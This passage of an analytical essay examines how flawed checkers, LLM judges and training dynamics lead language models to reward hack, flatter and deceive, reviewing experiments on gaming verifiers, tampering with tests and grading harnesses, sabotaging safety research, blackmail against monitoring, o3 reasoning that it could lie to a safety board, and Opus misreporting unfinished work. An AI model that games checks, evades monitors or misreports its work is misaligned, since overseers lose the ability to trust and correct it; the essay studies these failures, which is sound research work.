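| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

The score for an incomplete proof is a weighted average of the share of obligations it meets of each kind. For code, obligations about the program's final result have a weight of 1, and safety obligations, such as never reading beyond the end of a list, have a weight of 0.5. If a task has two result obligations and four safety obligations, a submission that fails one of each scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.58. The number of obligations comes from the original task, so a model cannot raise its score by adding easy ones.

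The team compared this reward with two other ways of training the same model, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The figures are the share of unseen tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of verified programs, for which the model's solution passed both the verifier and the audit.

| Training signal | Proof for existing code | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
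| Pass or fail from the verifier | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Share of obligations met | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The last two signals mark the same programs as correct, yet their results for code differ by more than 22 points. Ma and colleagues attribute this to groups of attempts in which every program fails. A pass-or-fail reward gives all these attempts the same score, so the model learns nothing from them, while the graded reward still gives higher scores to the attempts that came closest. How well training works therefore depends on more than the evaluator's accuracy. The experiment did not include human ratings, so it cannot show whether models learn to program better from a verifier than from people.

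In a further experiment, the model also had to fix a real bug in a software project. By the end of training, 88.1% of its programs came with a complete proof, but only 72.5% of its fixes passed the project's hidden tests. The proof was about a separate small program that captured the required behaviour, while the tests ran the project itself, so a complete proof did not guarantee that the project behaved the same way.

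### Whose limit is the specification gap?

Even if developers fixed every bug in the kernel and the software around it, the specification gap, the difference between what a checker formally requires and what its makers intended, would remain. In Lean's recommended process for untrusted proofs, someone writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. The Lean Language Reference acknowledges that this check is meaningful only if the statement in the trusted file is correct.

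Part of the gap comes from ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting that Lean rounds 1/4 down to 0. Both people and machines make them. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, language models translated most of the current benchmarks into Lean, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the models wrote every statement. A better translator, human or machine, would make fewer mistakes. Where the intended claim is definite, as with the Riemann hypothesis, the translation can be exactly right.

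Unclear intent is harder to remove because it is the only one of the four sources of checker failure that neither a proof nor a bug fix addresses. No translator can supply a preference that the user never formed. Specifications also get longer as software grows. A typical specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 lines long in the real projects that Ma and colleagues used. Someone has to read those lines and decide whether they describe what the project needs, and a tired or hurried reader may approve a bad specification, much as a rater may approve a bad answer. Human judgement then matters again, but the person misjudges the requirement rather than the AI's work.

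Improving the kernel cannot close the gap between the stated theorem and the intended one, because the kernel receives only the statement and the proof, and neither contains the intention. A human expert who grades strictly by the written requirement has the same limitation. If told to mark the proof of the faulty miniF2F theorem, the expert would have to accept it. Zhu could see that something was wrong only by comparing the theorem with the problem it was meant to express. The gap therefore limits any evaluator that works from a stated requirement, and human carelessness affects how wide it is.

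So neither explanation fits the proof of Problem 124 well. Aristotle correctly proved the statement it received, and nobody misjudged that proof, so the human-evaluation explanation applies only if we blame whoever wrote the statement. The imperfect-evaluation explanation applies only if an evaluator counts as imperfect for correctly checking a proof of the wrong statement.

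## What happens when only the checker is changed

DeepSeek's invalid proofs and o3's broken graphics code both look like habits from training. Researchers can test whether a flawed checker can cause such habits by training the same model twice and changing only the checker. If the model cheats only under the worse checker, the flaw was enough to cause the cheating in that setting. To test whether a model can learn to cheat without a flawed checker, researchers need a different experiment, in which the model learns only from correctly labelled work.

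### Two checkers for one puzzle

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained a model twice on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, states which go east and which go west, and asks for a rule that explains the difference. In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But a model can also get every train right by just repeating the labels, without explaining the difference.

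The laxer checker applies the submitted answer to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if the resulting labels are correct. The stricter one first renames every train and car, so that train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, but leaves the colours unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming because it depends only on the colours.

| Submitted answer | Lax checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
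| A train goes east if it has a red car | Accepts | Accepts |
| train0 goes east and train1 goes west | Accepts | Rejects |
| A train goes east if it has car0 | Accepts | Rejects |
| A train goes east if it has no blue car | Accepts | Accepts |

The third answer is a simplified version of one GPT-5 gave, which was written as a rule but only listed particular cars. The fourth shows that the strict checker also has limits. Two trains are too few to determine whether red or blue cars matter, so the checker accepts either rule.

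The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an openly documented family. Each run lasted about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. Under the lax checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. Then the lax score kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. Under the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

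The runs differed only in the checker, and no person rated an answer in either, so this is good evidence that a flawed automated checker can be enough to produce reward hacking. But the evidence comes from one small model, one kind of puzzle and one run with each checker. The gap also detects only answers that depend on names, so a wrong rule about colours that happened to fit the examples would pass both checkers and leave no gap.

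In the median example, training never changed the ratio of lookup tables to correct functions, because both earned full marks. The train shortcut can still become more common if training also affects how the model approaches a puzzle. Suppose one of eight answers repeats the labels and the other seven look for a rule, but only one finds it. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. Repeating the labels has an advantage of +0.75. Looking for a rule has an average advantage of (0.75 − 6 × 0.25) ÷ 7, or about −0.11, because most attempts fail. Training would then make the model less likely to look for a rule, even though a successful rule earns full marks.

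Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to finished models. GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 368 and GPT-5 on four, while eight models that had presumably never been through RLVR did not take it at all. But neither did the two standard Olmo 3 models they tested, which had been through RLVR. A version with longer training took it on 13. So RLVR does not always produce this habit, and comparing different companies' models cannot show which part of their training produced it.

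### Weak tests that made little difference

Zhang's experiment with MBPP, the collection of short programming tasks, had a different result. Zhang preregistered it, fixing the predictions and analysis before collecting the data. Five runs rewarded a small Qwen model for passing the original tests on 250 tasks, and five more rewarded the same model for passing the much larger extended test sets on those tasks. Each run lasted 400 steps.

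The weak tests did reward bad work. Before training, Zhang marked 77 tasks as leaky because some of the untrained model's programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On those tasks, 45.9% of the programs that earned a reward failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra ones, so all the positive advantage went to faulty programs.

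Yet the weak tests barely affected what the model learned. On new tasks, models trained on the extended tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. With 95% confidence, the true difference was below 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang set in advance for ruling out a meaningful loss. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. This share did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, though for one of them a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected.

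The better tests also had faults, so the experiment compared a very faulty checker with a less faulty one. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the better tests and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The others included correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected.

The wrong programs looked like genuine mistakes, with no sign of special-casing. The task with the most wrong programs had 55, all different. Zhang also sampled the models before training and kept the programs that passed the weak tests. Of 11 recurring errors, 9 were at least as common among these programs as after training. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let through errors the models were already making, and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests.

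This is a problem for the third step of the imperfect-evaluation explanation, in which optimisation makes wrongly rewarded work more common. Here the evaluator regularly rewarded bad work, but the bad work didn't become more common. One plausible reason is that a mistake on one programming task doesn't help on the next, whereas repeating the labels works on every train puzzle, so each success strengthens the same habit. But the two experiments also used different models, tasks and training software, and nobody has varied only how reusable a cheat is.

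### Checking how the agent worked

The Qwen team's experiment in *The Verification Horizon* is closer to how companies train coding agents but harder to interpret. The team first removed later versions of each project from its history and disabled network access where a task did not need it. A language model agent then checked the tasks for unclear instructions and for tests that did not match the instructions. Training an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, on the tasks that passed this filter improved its results on two of three benchmarks, with little change on the third.

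The team also reviewed what the agents did on their training tasks. Overall, 59.99% of runs passed.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up the fix in an outside source | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Shaping the code around the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
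| Overfitting to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the grading harness | 8.25% | 41.47% |

The team takes the low pass rates in the lower rows as a sign that its precautions had made those behaviours less effective. The rates could also be low because agents try these behaviours when they are stuck, as *Coding or Cheating?* found with searches for the answer. A cheat could then raise an agent's chance of passing a hard task and still have a below-average pass rate.

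Retrieving a solution clearly still earned reward, so the team added a monitor to training. It searched the record of each run for suspicious actions, such as opening the original fix, and reduced the reward when it found one. A language model regularly reviewed new runs, and the team added any recurring tricks to the monitor's list. The figures below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and the last row is the sum of the other two.

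| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, nothing suspicious | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, monitor triggered | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Judged by the tests alone, the monitored model was worse. It passed less often, but almost all of its passes were clean.

The drop from 28.57% to 0.56% probably overstates the improvement. The same monitor penalised the model in training and counted the cheats afterwards, so a model that had learned to cheat undetected would also have produced a low count. The paper's introduction credits both the task filter and the monitor, although this comparison varies only the monitor. The monitor's list also kept growing during training.

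The tests stayed the same, but the reward now depended on how the agent had worked as well as on the finished code. As with copied fixes, the result therefore supports the imperfect-evaluation explanation only if an evaluator that ignores how the work was done counts as imperfect.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

A model can also learn to cheat from examples that contain no cheating. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that changing the prompts in a certain way can produce a reward hacker "despite perfect labeling". The researchers showed this in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on coding problems with visible tests. One test in each problem was wrong, so a solution could pass them all only by special-casing that test.

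The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and warned that it would not be rewarded otherwise. It special-cased in 28% of its solutions. They then drew ten answers to each problem, used an LLM judge to discard the ones that cheated, and read the answers themselves, which caught two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest code. Finally, they removed the instruction to special-case if necessary from the prompts and trained the model to imitate these examples.

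The trained model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction to cheat in the training prompts, the same honest answers made the model cheat less. They also report that training on honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as training on examples of pure cheating with it. As one reader objected, that comparison exaggerates the effect, because a model that sees cheating only after an instruction to cheat may just learn to follow instructions.

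The main objection concerns the reasoning before each answer. The code did not exploit the tests, but half of the reasoning passages mentioned them, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect test, then decided to write the correct logic first. Training on such text may have taught the model to think about beating the tests even when nobody had asked it to, and it sometimes acted on those thoughts.

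The researchers agree that the reasoning probably matters, but they had not trained a model on the answers alone, which would show how much it matters. They also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. For every model, however, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in.

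The filter judged the code correctly, which suggests that a model can start cheating without any answer being wrongly rewarded. Someone who believes that reward hacking always needs a flawed evaluator could reply that the filter was flawed because it ignored the reasoning. But in Helff's experiment, checking the submitted answer was enough to prevent the cheating, and if an evaluator must also approve every thought that leads to a correct answer, hardly any evaluator could count as accurate. The researchers who used the filter do not think today's leading models learned to cheat this way, and their own model got the idea from an explicit instruction.

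Accurate scores can also spread a habit without any change of prompts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average level of a trait. For the simplified update in the median example, the equation reduces to

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, z)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, $A$ is the answer's advantage, and $\eta$ is the step size. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to score above average. For the lookup table, the covariance is 0.125 × 0.625, or about 0.078. Multiplying by the step size of 0.4 gives a rise of 3.1 percentage points, the same as before.

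Now suppose the scores contain no errors. Four of eight answers are correct, and the reasoning behind three of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones mentions the tests. Correct answers have an advantage of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5, so the covariance is (3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.125. One update raises the share of answers whose reasoning mentions the tests from 50% to 55%, although the scores depend only on correctness.

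*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found this pattern in a small simulation trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. Thinking about tests is harmless in itself, but the experiment with honest answers suggests it can lead to cheating.

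Changing the prompts can also stop a model from learning to cheat. The main method in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* is related to the inoculation prompting that Anthropic has tried. The model answers prompts that tell it not to misbehave, then is trained on those answers as if the prompts had allowed misbehaviour. This kept models from learning to special-case incorrect tests or overwrite evaluation functions, and from becoming sycophantic, even though the reward was unchanged. A flawed evaluator is therefore not always enough to cause these failures, because they also depend on the prompts.

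### Spread to new tasks

Imperfect evaluation mainly explains how a cheating habit starts, rather than why it spreads to tasks on which the model was never rewarded for cheating or why it persists after someone repairs the checkers. This explanation accounts well for the train puzzles, but not for the model that learned from honest answers. Explaining the spread also requires knowing what the model learned from the rewarded cheats.

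Training a model to cheat on some tasks can make it cheat more on others. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. When the models were trained only on tasks without oversight, the rate of cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to spread.

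Models trained on exploits also differ in how often they use new ones unprompted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, then testing them on 13 new types. Both found about 35% of the new exploits when told to look for them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Flaws in the evaluator cannot explain this difference.

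A habit could spread especially far if the model learned to work out what its grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. The program that drove a boat in circles was reward hacking without reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. If a model avoids special-casing only because it expects the grader to detect it, the model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

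The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The more the copies' behaviour differed in the direction their graders rewarded, the more reward-seeking the model was.

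The team applied this to checkpoints, copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The figures measure how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any documents, but it became mostly honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Across 14 coding tests of style preferences, later checkpoints also tended to side more with the grader, though the strength of this trend varied. Training changed the results much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

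Rewarding a model for cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to reward hack, its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The o3 results are weaker evidence about faulty graders, because nobody repeated that run with better ones. An accurate grader could also have reinforced reward-seeking, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward earns full marks.

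*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the increase in reward-seeking seen in o3. Automated rewards alone therefore do not seem to be enough to make a model more reward-seeking.

The variety of the training may help explain the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. If 10,000 training updates are divided equally among environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced by 5,000 updates when there are two environments, but by only 100 updates when there are 100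 environments. Working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced by all 10,000 in both cases.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The rarer it is, the more variety it needs, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. In both accounts, the pressure towards reward-seeking depends on how many environments reward it, not on how many errors the graders make, so repairing every checker would leave much of that pressure in place.

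Meinke, who also worked on the o3 experiment, believes that leading models now tend to become reward-seekers. As evidence of how badly this can generalise, Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded that action, so the models must have done it to get a high score. This inference about the models' motives is much weaker evidence than an experiment that changes what a model believes.

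### After the checker is repaired

GenProg, an automatic program repair system, stopped producing bad patches as soon as its tests ruled them out, because it started each search from scratch. A language model starts with the parameters from its earlier training, so it can keep cheating even when cheating isn't rewarded, as o3 did in METR's evaluations.

A simple habit should fade with further training. In the median example, adding a competent reader made the lookup table's advantage negative, so each time the model tried the table, training made it a little less likely to do so again. But if the model no longer tries the table, training can't penalise it further.

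Reward-seeking is harder to remove. A reward-seeking model that knew about the reader would write the correct function, as an honest model would. Højmark and colleagues argue that training then cannot penalise the underlying strategy, because it scores as well as honest work. Training may teach the model only which graders are strict, and the model could return to special-casing wherever it believed only the three tests counted.

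Evidence on this is still limited. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders, but they call that support preliminary. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which one branch used a "gold" reward, meant to reflect the real goal. Cheating in that branch fell to 3%, but the models kept the ability to cheat.

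Imperfect evaluation can explain how the habit started, but not why it fades in one model and survives in another once the flaw is gone. The train puzzles would be a good place to look for the reason. Someone could take the model that learned to repeat labels, train it with the strict checker until the habit disappeared, and then bring back the lax checker. If the shortcut returned much faster than the 250 steps it took to appear the first time, the retraining would have hidden the habit without removing it.

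## Whether flawed tests can account for sycophancy and deception

Most of the evidence for the imperfect-evaluation explanation concerns reward hacking. The human-evaluation explanation was meant to cover sycophancy and deception too, so its replacement should do the same. *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, already attributes both reward hacking and sycophancy to training with imperfect oversight. But imperfect oversight includes flawed test suites, and it is hard to see how a model could flatter a test suite.

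### Why flattery earns nothing from a test suite

Suppose the model in the median example praises the user's question in a comment on its lookup table and claims in a message that the function works for every list. The tests check neither addition, so the answer scores 1 with or without them. In the Price equation, the covariance between flattery and advantage is then zero, so training won't make flattery more common unless it happens to accompany code that passes.

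The false message earns nothing either, because the lookup table has its reward before anyone can believe the message.

Imperfect evaluation alone therefore cannot explain why one model flatters and another writes lookup tables. If an evaluator regularly rewards some bad work, a model may learn to exploit it, but the kind of exploit depends on what the evaluator responds to. Training directly rewards sycophancy only if the evaluator scores agreement above truth, and directly rewards deception only if the score depends on what the evaluator believes. A human rater can meet both conditions, but a unit test, though also imperfect, meets neither.

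Even evaluators of the same kind can differ in which wrong answers they accept. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. The judge received the correct answer and checked whether the model's answer matched it. One of their seven judges accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it was built from did so on 13%. A larger and newer judge accepted the brace on about 85% of problems but almost none of the other 13 tricks.

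Lyu and colleagues predicted which trick a model would exploit first from the number of rewards it would initially earn per training step, which they call its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step (256 in their runs), $p$ is how often the model uses the trick before training, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model uses one trick in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. That trick earns 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6.1 rewards per step. A trick that the model uses in 1% of answers and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the first should spread sooner even though the judge is better at catching it.

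The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick it adopted had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only 6. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, one judge accepted the brace 63% of the time, and the model exploited it in all three runs. That judge was built from a less accurate one, which the model exploited in only one run.

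The untrained model used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them in the examples it learned from before reinforcement learning. Runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation. The results help predict which of several available exploits will become dominant, but not how a model acquires them.

A prediction about sycophancy would likewise require a model that sometimes flatters and an evaluator that often accepts flattery in place of good work. Under the human-evaluation explanation, known human weaknesses, such as a liking for agreement, are a reason to expect the second. The wider explanation is not limited to human evaluators, so anyone using it to predict sycophancy has to establish whether each evaluator has such a weakness.

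### Judges that are persuadable but not human

LLM judges are a useful case here because they read the answers they grade, so tone, confidence and argument can affect their verdicts as they can a person's. If models learn to persuade these judges with falsehoods, training can reward something close to deception without a human evaluator.

One well-documented exploit of an LLM judge had little to do with persuasion. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with simulated smartphone apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier compares an agent's actions with a list of correct ones. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses an LLM judge to assess free text such as message content.

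When the team used an early version of this verifier as a reward, an agent exploited the judge by filling its messages with increasingly complex strings of code. This happened on search tasks, where the agent only had to send the user an answer. One task was to find which contact appeared most often in the user's calendar. The agent's message announced a result, then continued with a long series of nested "if" conditions that never named anyone, and the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues say such messages overwhelmed the judge. Adding a general check on the style of the text stopped the exploit.

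Almost any human reader would have rejected that message or a lone brace. So LLM judges have weaknesses that people do not, and a model trained against them may learn to produce nonsense instead of flattery. Froger and colleagues also compared their full verifier with an LLM judge working alone on 450 agent runs that people had labelled. Only 53% of the runs that the lone judge approved were successful, compared with 99% for the full verifier.

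*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes two different exploits within one project. In one, some agents could read the answer key in files left over from earlier evaluations. In the other, an automatic optimiser was rewriting a model's instructions to get higher scores from a judge that favoured certain keywords, and it made the model begin every explanation with a block of those words.

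LLM judges can also accept answers that are wrong but convincing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou checked the answers against the correct ones to measure accuracy, but did not use the results in training.

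The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the model's wrong answers to other judges, which had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Accepted earlier wrong answers | Accepted later wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
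| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The later wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. The later answers were not padded with persuasive language. Zhou also ran a control that rewarded agreement with the answer key and left the rest of the training unchanged. The judge's approval then rose only slightly more than accuracy, which rose by about three percentage points. The judge's errors therefore caused the inflated approval.

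When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, wrong answers became more convincing in only three of five runs. The effect can also occur without training. When a judge picked its favourite from 16 programs written for the same task, its approval exceeded the true pass rate by 59 points, compared with 20 points for a single program.

This resembles what Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators, except that no person rated the answers. Zhou did not test whether the wrong answers would convince people. But they also fooled judges from other companies, so their success was not due only to a quirk of one judge.

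The judges erred partly because they saw the proposed answer before working out their own. Even when instructed to recompute the answer, the Qwen judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. Answering first works only if the judge can solve the problem, and on programming tasks it made the smallest judge slightly worse.

Someone who traces all AI misbehaviour to human judgement can reply that LLM judges learned from human writing, and often from human ratings, so they may have learned to overrate work that looks plausible. That could well explain why they accepted the neat but wrong answers, but it poorly explains why they accepted the brace and the tangle of code, which people would reject.

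The evidence for sycophancy is weaker. The strongest is a small effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they trained a model against LLM judges. Still, the two results suggest that both failures can arise without a human rater. They require an evaluator that reads the work and can be swayed by its presentation, which excludes unit tests and proof checkers.

### Deception that the tests never rewarded

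A flawed test could still lead to deception indirectly, if learning to cheat on tests changed how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an early experiment on a similar effect, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded first sycophancy and later more serious cheating. The model sometimes went on to tamper with its own reward, which none of the training tasks had involved.

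In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic began instead with coding tests that a model could pass by cheating. They took the programming environments from Anthropic's real training. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on invented documents, a method that *Shallow Beliefs* also uses.

The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tests. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and disrupted monitoring. In one test, they tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of cases. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Human ratings did not cause the deception in this case, but relying on them could have hidden it.

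The Anthropic team also tried inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. The tests were just as easy to cheat and the model still cheated, but it showed far less of the wider misbehaviour.

*Shallow Beliefs* repeated the comparison with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The researchers took 103 programming problems, made the tests incorrect, and let the model cheat by exiting before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. Its instructions hinted at both methods. After training, the researchers measured ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving a user without being asked to, using blackmail to stop a planned monitoring system, and inventing a rule violation by a colleague.

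| Training | Learned to cheat | Average misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 in individual runs |
| Faulty tests, with a prompt that calls cheating acceptable | Yes | Close to models that never learned to cheat |
| Documents that call cheating acceptable, then faulty tests | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs |

Models trained on a repaired version of the tests did not show the increase seen in the first row. This is good evidence that a faulty automated test can help cause deception, even though a test has no beliefs to exploit. The models in the first two rows learned to cheat on the same faulty tests, but one addition to the prompt changed how they behaved elsewhere, so the flaw in the tests does not determine whether cheating turns into deception.

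For the third row, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the models not trained on the documents. Some of the bad behaviour began before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model more likely to interfere with monitoring.

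The researchers suspect that models learn from the text they first train on to associate reward hacking with wider misconduct, and that the documents strengthened this association instead of replacing it. In another experiment, they created a new association by training a model on documents in which reward hackers preferred consequentialist answers, which judge actions by their results, to moral questions. After that model learned to cheat on the coding tests, it gave such answers much more often, but a model that learned to cheat without those documents did not.

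Cheating on tests can therefore spread to whatever the model already associates with cheating, such as blackmail or a view about ethics. Imperfect evaluation explains why the model cheats, but not why it associates cheating with these other things. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also treats reward hacking as distinct from strategic deception, which requires a degree of goal-directedness that cheating on a test does not.

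Cheating also spreads to wider misbehaviour less reliably than the Anthropic result suggests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce that result at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their models learned to cheat but showed low rates of wider misbehaviour, and inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. The experiment provides little evidence on whether inoculation prompting works, because the rates were so low and the margins of error wide, as is acknowledged in the discussion below their post. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports another case where cheating did not turn into serious misconduct. It also notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues used invented documents. The spread cannot depend on those documents, since the models in the first row of the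 table never saw any.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined o3 during reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. Over time, the model reasoned more about how its work would be graded and who might be watching. The researchers ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' evaluations and found no misbehaviour. However, the model very rarely cheated successfully during this training, so there was little cheating that could have led to wider misbehaviour.

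The model still deceived in other tests. In one, it answered a private survey about its plans and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. In one run, it considered whether anyone could catch it and reasoned that the board could not check, "So we can lie". The rate of misbehaviour in this test was high from the start and changed little during training, so OpenAI's results do not show that the training caused the lying.

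### Work that is hard to check

What others can check is also central to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Ryan Greenblatt published in April 2026. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large tasks to complete on their own. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without making it clear. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking", a general tendency to make work look successful, which may make the work itself worse.

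In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model presented the old functions as a feature for compatibility with earlier code. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it admitted it had not.

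Neither flawed automated tests nor human error explains this pattern well on its own. Greenblatt saw the problems mostly on large or difficult tasks that differed from ordinary software work and were hard to check with a program. If automated scoring were the main cause, the problems should be worst on ordinary coding tasks, which developers can easily score with tests. If the cause were specifically human error, AI reviewers should have been harder to fool, but they also accepted misleading reports, occasionally even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.

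Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how hard-to-check work is graded in training. On this view, the effort needed to tell real success from apparent success matters more than whether the evaluator is a person, a model or a program. A person with three minutes to check a claim about a long passage is in much the same position as an LLM judge without an answer key. This view predicts that misleading work should appear where success is hard to check, which is more specific than saying "the evaluator is imperfect".

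Difficulty of checking is easy to confuse with difficulty of doing the work, however. Zhou's experiment varied the second. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{approval rate} - a = (1-a)f - am$$

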